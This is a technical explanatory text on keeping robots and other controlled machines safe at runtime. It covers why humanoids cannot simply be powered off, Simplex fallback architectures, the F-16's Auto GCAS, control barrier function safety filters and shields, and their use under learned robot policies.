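A walking humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. According to the study, the average current humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and one could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. Braking the joints does not solve the problem, because the robot may be off balance when they lock.

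Ordinary machine standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid needs a working balance controller to stay upright. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

In their work cell, which measures 3 m by 1.5 m, a Unitree G1 humanoid moves small cubes between two stations. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing its beams, protects the open side. The parts that detect a person and send the stop message are certified, but the message goes to a program on the robot's ordinary computer, which tells the walking controller to stand still. Nobody has established a failure rate for this last step. If the balance controller itself has crashed, the robot will still fall even if the message arrives.

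Prather and Keller also point out that a robot stopping in mid-stride may need to move further to regain its balance, and could hit someone as it does. Most safety standards say that a stop must not introduce new hazards. Whether the stop succeeds also depends on the robot's posture and surroundings at that moment, so the robot can fall even when no part has broken. Failures per hour, the usual measure for safety equipment, is therefore a poor measure of the risk. When the study group reported in 2025, there were no test methods for validating safety functions that keep a robot balanced.

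The group gives one approach as an illustration, without recommending it as a standard. The robot would have a safety zone with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its direction of movement. When a person entered the zone, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and adopt a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. This seems promising because the fall itself would need no controller. However, for a humanoid of average height, the zone would be about 3.3 m across, which is a lot of floor space in a busy factory.

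A stop that keeps the robot upright works only from some states. Sun and colleagues define a state's stoppability as the probability that a particular fallback controller will bring the robot to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. A state counts as stoppable if this probability is at least a chosen threshold, α. The stoppable states are a recoverable set for that controller, except that recovery has a probability of at least α instead of being guaranteed.

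Computing this set exactly is impractical for a machine with so many joints and contacts. The researchers instead take recorded states of the real robot, trigger the stop from each one in a simulator and train a neural network to predict the outcomes. Most states are easy to stop from, so later rounds of training concentrate on the kinds of states the network got wrong. On the robot, the network triggers a stop whenever its estimate falls below α. A higher α leaves more margin but interrupts the work more often. Sun and colleagues have run the network on a real G1, but it covers only a known task in a known environment.

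*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) aims for a single stopping policy that works across tasks. In simulation, the policy succeeded from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states, which came from motion-capture recordings unlike its training data. If a real robot had the same success rate and someone stopped it once a day, a stop would fail about once a month. The test states may be harder than those in ordinary factory work, so the real failure rate could be lower.

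The system also chooses between attempting a stop and switching to a policy for falling. It wrongly chose to stop in about 4 percent of the states from which stopping would fail. Both research projects make humanoids safer to stop, but neither provides nearly as much assurance as two contactors.

ISO is still drafting a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics*, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, on legs or on wheels. By June 2026 the draft had reached consultation within the responsible committee. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean completion around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces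 that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home.

### What a switch can reach

A switch that cuts the power is enough if brakes, friction or gravity then bring the machine to a harmless state and keep it there. This works for floor robots on level ground, conveyors, trains in the open and robot arms with spring-applied brakes and a secure grip. A car can stop in its lane with its brakes alone, but it needs a controller to get out of traffic. Aircraft, burning trains in tunnels and walking humanoids need a controller, human or automatic, that keeps working throughout the emergency. Premise 1 can still hold for these machines, but premise 4 is much harder to satisfy, because someone has to show that this controller is simple enough to check and will not fail together with the one it replaces.

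## Switching to a verified fallback controller

An aircraft or a walking humanoid needs a working controller until an emergency is over, so cutting the power does not save it. A simpler, verified fallback controller can take over when the complex one is about to move the machine outside the recoverable set.

In Sha's sorting example, the verified bubble sort is the fallback for the unverified fast sorter. Sha sets the timer based on the fast sorter's claimed speed, so the longest possible wait is roughly the timer's limit plus the time for one bubble sort. If someone later verifies a faster algorithm, it can replace bubble sort and shorten the wait.

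Controlling a machine is harder than sorting a list, partly because it is difficult to check whether a command is correct. A fallback controller also has to start from whatever state the complex controller has left the machine in, whereas bubble sort can start again from the original list. The system therefore has to check, before each command takes effect, that the machine would still be recoverable.

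Sha's design for doing this is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- The plant is the machine itself, such as an aircraft or a rover.
- The complex controller does the ordinary work.
- The fallback controller continuously computes a safe command for the current state.
- The decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the plant.

Only the fallback controller and the decision logic need verification. They also have to run on time, and Sha suggests building them into a dedicated chip so that a fault in the operating system cannot stop them.

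*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces Simplex to engineers who wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes it more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Crenshaw applied it to the camera system of a laboratory where model cars had been colliding. Afterwards the system reported the cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so that other software could stop any car whose position was in doubt. Because a camera makes many reports, a 1 percent error rate could still cause collisions, so stopping the doubtful cars may have mattered more than the better accuracy.

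Long use can also justify trust in a fallback controller. Sha calls the Boeing 777's secondary control laws simple because little about them remains unchecked after 25 years of service on the 747. By this measure, which Sha calls residual complexity, even an intricate program is simple if it has been formally verified and not changed since. A service record is weaker evidence than a proof, especially when it comes from a different aircraft, but it includes real weather and faults, which a proof may leave out.

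### States from which the fallback can recover

The constraint set contains every state that currently meets the safety requirement. This includes some states that the recoverable set leaves out, such as that of the speeding car two feet from the wall.

A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts in the set stays in it while that controller is in charge. The recoverable set must be forward invariant under the fallback controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the recoverable set depends on the controller as well as the machine, so two fallback controllers for the same car can have different recoverable sets. The largest such set that any controller could achieve with the machine's actuators is called the viability kernel.

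They illustrate this with a machine moving in a straight line toward a wall. Its position *x*₁ is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, and *x*₂ is its speed toward the wall. It can speed up or brake at a rate of at most 1. Braking to a stop takes a distance of *x*₂²/2, and the distance available is −*x*₁, so a machine moving toward the wall is recoverable as long as

*h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0.

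This is the earlier rule for a braking car, *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, with *a* equal to 1. If the machine is standing still or moving away, it is recoverable anywhere in front of the wall.

The formula also makes it easy to prove forward invariance. If *u* is the machine's acceleration, *h* changes at a rate of −2*x*₂(1 + *u*). Under full braking *u* is −1, so a machine that begins braking with *h* at or above zero keeps the same *h* until it stops. Its speed is then zero, so it is *h*/2 from the wall. For example, a machine 2 units from the wall with a speed of 1 has an *h* of 3 and stops 1.5 units from the wall. If it brakes less than fully, *h* falls. The complex controller may reduce *h* freely, provided that the fallback takes over before *h* drops below zero.

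### Allowing for the delay

The formula assumes braking can begin at any instant, but a computer makes decisions at intervals. Until the next decision, the machine carries out the last command it received, which may have been the worst one possible.

Suppose a robot with roughly the speed and acceleration limits of the Create 3 approaches a staircase at 0.3 m/s and can brake at 0.9 m/s². Its stopping distance is 0.3² / (2 × 0.9) = 0.05 m, or 5 cm. But if its decision logic runs every 0.05 seconds, the planner may accelerate at 0.9 m/s² for a whole period before the fallback can act:

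- distance covered during the period: 0.3 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.016 m
- speed at the end of the period: 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.345 m/s
- braking distance from that speed: 0.345² / (2 × 0.9) = 0.066 m

The total is 8.2 cm. If the fallback waits until the robot is 5 cm from the edge, the robot may go over, even though the braking formula is correct. The delay adds 3.2 cm, and the robot covers half of that while speeding up and half while losing the extra speed. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the robot would need 11.9 cm.

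*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) builds this allowance into the switching rule. A command counts as recoverable only if the machine will still be in the recoverable set one time step later. The decision logic can check this by simulating one step or, if the machine's behavior is uncertain, by computing all the states it could reach in that time. It can also skip the prediction and use a recoverable set that the designers have shrunk by the most the state could change in one step.

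Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 20 cm to stop. The researchers add 20 cm as a safety distance and 1 cm for obstacles that stick out between the beams of its 32 distance sensors. At full speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 41 cm.

### Regions computed in advance and simulated recoveries

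Most machines have no formula as simple as the one for the wall. Engineers can still try to compute a recoverable set before the machine runs, which Hobbs and colleagues call an explicit approach. The decision logic then only has to check whether the current state is in the set, which takes little computing power. In practice it engages the fallback when the margin *h* falls to a small positive threshold. (One equation in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has this inequality reversed. Taken literally, it would engage the fallback where the machine is safest and leave the complex controller in charge at the edge.)

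The computation becomes much harder as the number of variables grows, and the methods often find a set much smaller than the true one, so the fallback takes over earlier than it needs to. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) automatically derives a switching condition that is quick to evaluate from a barrier certificate, a function like *h* that proves the fallback keeps the machine out of unsafe states. In simulations of a small power grid run by a neural network, the fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. The grid stayed safe even when the researchers tampered with the neural network's inputs.

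In an implicit approach, the decision logic checks each command while the machine runs. Before accepting a command, it simulates what would happen if the fallback took over immediately afterwards. The simulated path has to stay within the constraint set and end in a small set of states already known to be safe. A car could end by standing still in a safe place, and a spacecraft near a satellite could end in a closed orbit around the satellite that needs no thrust. Because the machine can remain in the final set, a few seconds of simulation can establish safety for an unlimited time.

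Simulation is easier to adapt to changing surroundings, since engineers only need to update the model instead of recomputing the whole set. However, predictions become less accurate further ahead, and a simulation that checks the path only at intervals may miss a brief violation between checks. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a controller that kept accelerating toward the wall, the two approaches behaved almost identically, so the choice depends mostly on which computation is feasible.

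### Returning control

The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. An unlatched design returns it as soon as the switching condition no longer holds. If the complex controller is still driving the machine toward a wall, the machine may alternate between accelerating and braking hard many times a second, which wears out the actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched design keeps the fallback in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the return.

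In Phan and colleagues' rover, the complex controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away, about twice the distance at which the fallback takes over at full speed. Four more steps must then pass before another switch is possible. The return rule mostly affects how well the machine works and has little effect on safety, because the decision logic keeps checking every command.

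The right rule also depends on what the fallback can do. If it can only brake or pull up, it has to return control before the machine can finish its task. Hobbs and colleagues call this a recovery controller and distinguish it from a reversionary controller, which completes the task itself with some loss of performance. The 777's secondary control laws seem closer to a reversionary controller, since they can fly the aircraft.

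### Auto GCAS

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the complex controller. In May 2016, less than two years after it was introduced on the aircraft, the system saved an unconscious pilot over Arizona. The rescue is unusually clear evidence that such a system works, because the pilot could not have pulled up.

Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares this path with a stored digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the two intersect, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It stays engaged until the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, then returns control.

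The system always uses this maneuver instead of working out the best one for each situation. Its developers could therefore verify the maneuver in advance, and the onboard computer has less to do. Pilots also learn it in training, which made them more willing to trust the system. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine maneuvers. When several maneuvers are available, a common approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it.

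Two such systems on one aircraft can conflict, since a dive to avoid another aircraft may lead to a crash into the ground. An integrated system can rule out such dives, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify, but something has to decide which acts first. One design handles the most urgent threat first, as a pilot would, and may cross a less important boundary to do so.

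The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose is too high relative to the airflow. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during landings. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low-level flying, which gives less protection.

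Each of these exceptions means the system will not prevent some crashes. For example, it will not stop an aircraft from descending into a hill while landing. The exceptions still seem worthwhile, because the system protects nobody if pilots turn it off.

The 1995 study of nuisance activations gave the developers a design criterion of 1.5 seconds of time available. Time available measures how late a recovery starts, and it is zero if the aircraft would just scrape the ground. The criterion came from pilots' ratings after each dive of the recovery's timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the maneuver was. An earlier recovery may annoy the pilot, and a recovery with no time left ends in a crash. The aircraft over Arizona was losing more than 900 feet per second, and at that rate 1.5 seconds covers about 1,350 feet of altitude. Errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the predicted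 path all have to fit within that margin.

Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew that it was 98 percent reliable. A collision-avoidance system matters only when the pilot is already about to crash, so if the figure means that 98 percent of recoveries succeed, the system would prevent nearly all of those crashes. The same reliability would be far too low for a primary flight controller.

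### Retraining the complex controller

In the original Simplex design, a complex controller that proposes an unrecoverable command stays switched off until someone turns it back on. Returning control automatically helps little if the controller then repeats its mistake. Phan and colleagues address this in their Neural Simplex design, where the complex controller is a neural network that keeps learning while the fallback is in charge. The network still proposes commands, but they go to a simulator instead of the machine. The training algorithm penalizes commands that would have been unrecoverable and rewards those that perform well.

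The researchers ran their rover from 10,000 random starting positions in a field of 12 obstacles, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of the runs. They then tested the network without the safety layer from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

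Retraining with about 71,000 updates helped more than ordinary training did with over three million extra steps, probably because the updates concentrated on situations that the rover actually met. The rover still needs the safety layer because eight failures remained. Neural Simplex makes the fallback act less often, but it doesn't shrink the trusted part, because engineers must still certify both the fallback and the decision logic.

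The researchers also found that a safety layer can spoil a network's training. They trained networks to balance a pendulum and replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one from the fallback. Networks that learned only from the replacement commands proposed an unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs. Networks that received a penalty for their own bad commands proposed none. Developers who train a controller behind a safety layer should record what the layer blocked, because the replacement commands alone give the controller little information about its own mistakes.

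Their other example is a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back an excessive dose, so the most the fallback can do is turn off the pump. The decision logic must therefore predict whether blood sugar will fall too low even without more insulin. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs. By then, retraining had improved the network enough that the fallback did not act in the remaining 9,600. However, their recoverable set accounts only for low blood sugar. A patient cannot safely go without insulin for long, so this fallback is safe only if control eventually returns to the network.

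### Doing without a verified fallback

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the fallback controller from the trusted part. Their decision logic always holds a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe forever. At each step:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The unverified fallback controller extends it into a complete plan, for example one that ends with the machine standing still.
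3. The decision logic simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

If either controller makes a mistake, or the simulation takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan. It therefore stays safe as long as it started with a safe plan, the decision logic is correct, and the simulator matches the real machine.

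A decision logic that rejected every new plan would meet the definition of safety. The researchers therefore also prove that the complex controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision logic accepts every safe plan.

The researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew toward its center. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart, which the researchers adapted to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex was required to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, and the closest they came was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft circled one another as if at a roundabout, which nobody had programmed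 them to do. With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them stay closer to their intended routes.

Computing speed may limit the method. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the aircraft chose a new maneuver every two seconds. If one processor simulated all 15 aircraft in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in those two seconds, while an aircraft in this test needed almost a minute to reach the center. Running out of time would not cause a collision, but the aircraft would keep following old plans. The design also requires verifying a larger decision logic and its simulator instead of the fallback, which is an improvement only if these are easier to check.

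### Using learned perception in the safety layer

A safety layer for a car has to detect obstacles as well as brake. An earlier design called Perception Simplex uses a lidar method that provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the layer has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a car parked in the next lane.

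*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, lets the safety layer use lane positions from the machine-learned software it guards. The layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, stops accelerating for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. It can also send the obstacles it detects to the planner, so that the planner has a chance to find a safe route before the layer brakes.

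Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer to rely on unverified software. The researchers prove that a layer can use an unverified function and keep its original guarantee, provided that function neither feeds into the function the layer guards nor depends on it. For example, the layer still prevents a collision if only the learned obstacle detector fails. The layer may not use anything that feeds into the detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both.

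The new design is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose each fault alone has a 50 percent chance of causing a dangerous driving decision, and a lane fault has a 50 percent chance of misleading the layer. The researchers' formulas then give a 75 percent chance of a dangerous decision without any layer, 50 percent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 percent with the new design. They accept the increase because neither design guarantees anything once lane detection has failed, and because a car that cannot find its lane is dangerous anyway.

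This is reasonable only if such double failures are rare. In the test vehicle, a single end-to-end model detects both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so one bad input might well affect both. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

### Several fallbacks on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a delivery robot two verified fallback controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one usually recovers sooner. The complex controller may continue as long as either fallback could take over. In simulation, this gave the complex controller slightly more freedom, letting the robot drift an average of 44 cm from its path before a fallback stepped in, compared with 41 cm and 39 cm for the two fallbacks alone.

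The researchers also compute a separate recoverable set in advance for each range of path curvature, which takes about 100 minutes for each controller. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path and uses only the sets that apply. On the real robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

The robot had to stay within 1 meter of its path while the researchers reversed the complex controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting a single step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 meters. They then moved to a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally to the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation for circular paths of one curvature in simulation and three on the real robot.

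| Prediction | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for its equations, but those equations left out wheel slip, actuator delays and limits on acceleration. Premise 1 failed because the robot had left the real recoverable set while the decision logic still placed it inside the calculated one. Looking further ahead restored a margin, but the researchers found the necessary distance by trial and error, and a wet sidewalk or a heavier parcel might require a longer one.

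They then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver to drive the robot around an urban test track. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 meters of the path, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second. For this test they predicted 12 steps ahead. Predicting 10 steps had sometimes failed and predicting 15 had not, but three runs are too few to show that 12 is enough.

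## Correcting unsafe commands instead of switching controllers

Switching to a fallback controller and back can jerk the machine repeatedly at the edge of the recoverable set. A safety filter corrects the command instead. It applies the command closest to the requested one that keeps the machine recoverable, so the correction starts small and grows as the danger gets nearer. (Many researchers use the term "safety filter" for switching designs too.)

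Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues compare the two approaches in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, using a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep nearly upright. For six seconds, the main controller applies the motor's full torque, reversing its direction every two seconds. In the switching design, the fallback takes over for 0.01 seconds whenever the pendulum reaches the edge of the recoverable set. The pendulum stays within its limits, but the torque jumps rapidly between the two controllers' commands. Longer takeovers would reduce this chattering but give the main controller less control. With a safety filter, the chattering disappears, and the torque jumps only when the requested torque does.

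### A filter for a robot near an edge

Most such filters rely on a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive in the recoverable set and negative outside it. At every state, at least one available command must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin *h* may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls with the margin and reaches zero at the edge. A theorem that Nagumo published in 1942 requires only that *h* not fall at the edge itself, which is enough for a switching design. The barrier condition also applies further inside, so the machine slows down before it reaches the edge.

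At each step the filter finds the command *u* that minimizes (*u* − *u*_requested)² among the commands that satisfy the condition and that the actuators can carry out. For machines whose equations of motion are linear in the command, this is a small quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

Suppose a robot is at distance *d* from an edge, approaches it at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*. Let *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on. If *u* is the robot's acceleration toward the edge, the distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so

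d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*.

Substituting this into the barrier condition and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

With only one command to choose, the optimization amounts to taking the smaller of the requested acceleration and this limit. For a speed of 0.3 m/s, a braking rate of 0.9 m/s² and an *α* of 5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the edge | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | Effect |
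|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cm | 50 cm | 6.6 m/s² | None, because the robot cannot accelerate that fast |
| 11 cm | 6 cm | 0 | The robot may not speed up |
| 10 cm | 5 cm | −0.15 m/s² | Gentle braking |
| 5 cm | 0 | −0.9 m/s² | Full braking |

A switching layer would let the robot continue at 0.3 m/s until it was 5 cm from the edge and then brake as hard as possible. The filtered robot starts braking at 11 cm, then moves forward more and more slowly if the planner keeps commanding it toward the edge. The value of *α* sets how early braking starts. At the same speed, the robot starts braking at 35 cm if *α* is 1, and at 5.6 cm if *α* is 50, which is almost the same as switching.

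*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) works through the same case for a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². By its formulas, a switching layer starts braking fully 3.6 m from the obstacle, while a filter with an *α* of 2 starts braking gently at 6.6 m.

As long as *h* is not negative, the limit in the robot example never falls below −*a*, so the brakes can always comply. A simpler rule that only required the speed to stay below *αd* would not guarantee this. At 6 cm and 0.3 m/s, the robot would just meet that rule, but to keep meeting it, it would have to brake at 1.5 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. The filter would then have no permitted command. Wabersich and colleagues describe finding valid barrier functions for machines with limited actuators as an open research question.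 The formula also assumes that commands take effect instantly, so a real filter needs an extra margin for delay, just as a fallback controller does.

### Reachability, predictive filters and shields

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible recoverable set when nobody can derive it by hand. For each state, it computes the smallest distance the machine would ever have from violating the safety requirement under the best possible control. The state is recoverable if that distance is not negative. To allow for wind or model errors, the calculation can use the worst disturbance for the machine at every moment.

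A computer normally does this on a grid of states before the machine runs. The pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and its speed of rotation. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points, about 20,000 in all, and the calculation took about a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per variable, each additional variable makes the grid 100 times larger, so six variables would need a trillion points. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint.

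Predictive safety filters don't need the grid. At each step, the filter simulates a recovery, as some switching designs do, but it searches for a recovery plan instead of using a fixed fallback. It picks the plan whose first command is closest to the requested one. The machine carries out only that command, and then the filter searches again. In the example from Hess and colleagues, the plan covers 1.5 seconds and only has to end with the vehicle stopped or moving away from the obstacle. This works at speeds up to 7.5 m/s, the most the vehicle can lose in 1.5 seconds.

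The number of unknowns in the search grows in proportion to the number of variables and the length of the plan, far more slowly than a grid grows. However, the search has to finish while the machine is moving, and for complicated machines it is hard to determine how long it might take. On the pendulum, a filter that looked 20 steps ahead altered the commands less than any other practical method, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. When the filter looked only two steps ahead, it altered the commands the most.

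Choosing the closest command at each moment does not always minimize the total interference. Wabersich and colleagues also computed what an ideal filter would do if it had access to all the future commands, which a real filter lacks. It would override the main controller near the start and leave its commands unchanged from 1.8 seconds onward, because the early correction would leave the pendulum able to withstand the later commands.

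In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, this kind of safety layer is often called a shield. It blocks or replaces unsafe actions during training and often stays in place afterwards. If the robot's world has few enough states, a computer can list the permitted actions for each state in advance, but this list grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the reachability grid does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests two alternatives for larger problems. One uses a neural network to estimate whether the current state is safe. The other simulates a recovery after each proposed action, so the computation it needs depends mainly on the simulator.

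A perfect shield blocks only the actions that would take the system outside the largest recoverable set. Hsu and colleagues show that a controller trained behind such a shield can learn the best safe behavior without considering safety itself. A shield that uses a smaller set may block that behavior. The controller may come to depend on either kind of shield, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks did when they learned only from replacement commands.

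### Filters under learned policies

Since 2025, several groups have put filters under neural networks on real robots. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a walking policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The filter uses barrier functions to keep the joints within their position and speed limits and to stop the robot's limbs from hitting each other. The policy had been trained to respect such limits, but without the filter it broke them 10.04 times per second on the real robot. The filter reduced this to 0.80 times per second, and on a Kinova robot arm it eliminated violations.

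The filter prevented every violation in simulation, so the remaining ones on the humanoid probably come from model errors. The robot has no force sensors in its feet, and the filter's estimate of outside forces lags when a foot hits the ground. The researchers prove that if the resulting error is bounded, the joint speeds can exceed their limits only by an amount proportional to the error. This guarantee does not hold if no command satisfies all the constraints. When there were no violations to correct, the filter did not worsen the policy's performance. At aggressive walking speeds, the robot kept going for longer because the filter prevented violations that would have shut it down.

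Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, directly compared switching with correction. A robot arm had to pick up an open bag of candy without spilling any. Nobody has a formula for spilling, so the researchers trained their safety layers on camera images labeled as showing a spill or not. A diffusion policy, a neural network that generates actions by gradually refining random noise, controlled the lifting. Each version ran 60 times:

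| | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching layer | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Filter | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Switching prevented every spill but produced no additional successful lifts. The filter increased successful lifts because it let the arm continue with a modified movement, such as sliding the bag along the table. Even with no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5 percent.

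*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting commands can make a diffusion policy fail. The policy learns from demonstrations, and a filter that pushes the arm aside can leave it in a position that no demonstration covered, where the policy behaves unpredictably. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policy succeeded 91 percent of the time without a safety filter but only 4 percent with a barrier-function filter. The paper's alternative, which only slows or stops the arm along its intended path, succeeded in 69 to 72 percent of runs. The researchers also report a 37 percent advantage over reactive filters on a real robot working with people. The command numerically closest to the requested one is therefore not always the easiest for the policy to continue from. Braking along the path suits an arm on a fixed base,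 but it would not help a humanoid that has to step sideways to keep its balance.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter under a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated tasks on cluttered tables, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 49.1 to 55.5 percent, because fewer collisions ruined the attempt. But in the tasks that varied the object to be moved, completion fell from 49.5 to 39.0 percent. Some of these tasks failed because the model tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. On a real arm, the filter kept the robot clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly got in its way, but the researchers did not measure a collision rate.

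Moving obstacles remain difficult. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes tests in which a filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62 to 27.27 percent, while task success fell only slightly, from 62.93 to 61.38 percent. This is a large improvement, but the filter still allowed a collision in more than a quarter of runs, which is far from the guarantee in the six-premise argument.

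### Whether the layer is still minimal

The filter for the robot near an edge needs a distance, a speed and one line of arithmetic. On the real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues use two lidars and two stereo cameras to map a 1.5-meter cube at a resolution of 1 cm, which takes more than three million cells. The computer solves a partial differential equation on two grids 40 times a second to turn the map into a barrier function. The filter runs 150 times a second.

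In their timing tests on a high-end graphics card, the quadratic program took 1.35 milliseconds out of a total of 8.5. Most of the added complexity is therefore in perceiving the surroundings and building the barrier function rather than in correcting the command. The guarantee holds only if the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is. The software also has to erase the robot's arm and the object it is supposed to pick up from the map, or the filter would steer the arm away from them. A neural network locates that object, and if it makes a mistake, the software could erase a real obstacle.

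Some designs depend even more on the controller whose commands they correct. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's internal attention to determine which object the policy is about to pick up, and then stops treating that object as an obstacle. If the policy targets the wrong object, the filter may make the same mistake. This conflicts with premise 4, that the layer does not fail together with the controller, and violates the condition under which Bansal and colleagues proved that a safety layer can safely use unverified software. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) keeps the layer separate from a four-legged robot's walking policy, but its filter uses a full physics model of the robot to search for safer footholds.

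Hess and colleagues warn that proving a recoverable set valid can take as much effort as validating the controller itself. A layer that needs such a proof may still be worthwhile if many controllers can use it, but it is no longer simple enough to check in an afternoon. Trusting it also requires evidence about its sensors and software, as well as sound mathematics.

### Hand-derived barriers and learned filters

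A barrier formula derived by hand keeps the system safe whatever the controller commands, provided that the model and the sensors are good enough. Learned filters replace the formula with a neural network's estimate, which is sometimes wrong, so their guarantees are at best statistical.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proposes a layer that monitors its own errors. A network estimates from images how safe the next action would be. After each step, the layer compares this estimate with a new one based on what happened. If the first estimate was too optimistic, the layer increases the safety margin that later estimates must meet for the main controller to continue. When an estimate falls below the margin, the layer switches to a learned safe policy. The paper proves that, in the long run, the share of steps on which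 the estimate was too optimistic by more than the margin will not exceed a rate that the user chooses. One of its driving simulations uses a rate of 20 percent.

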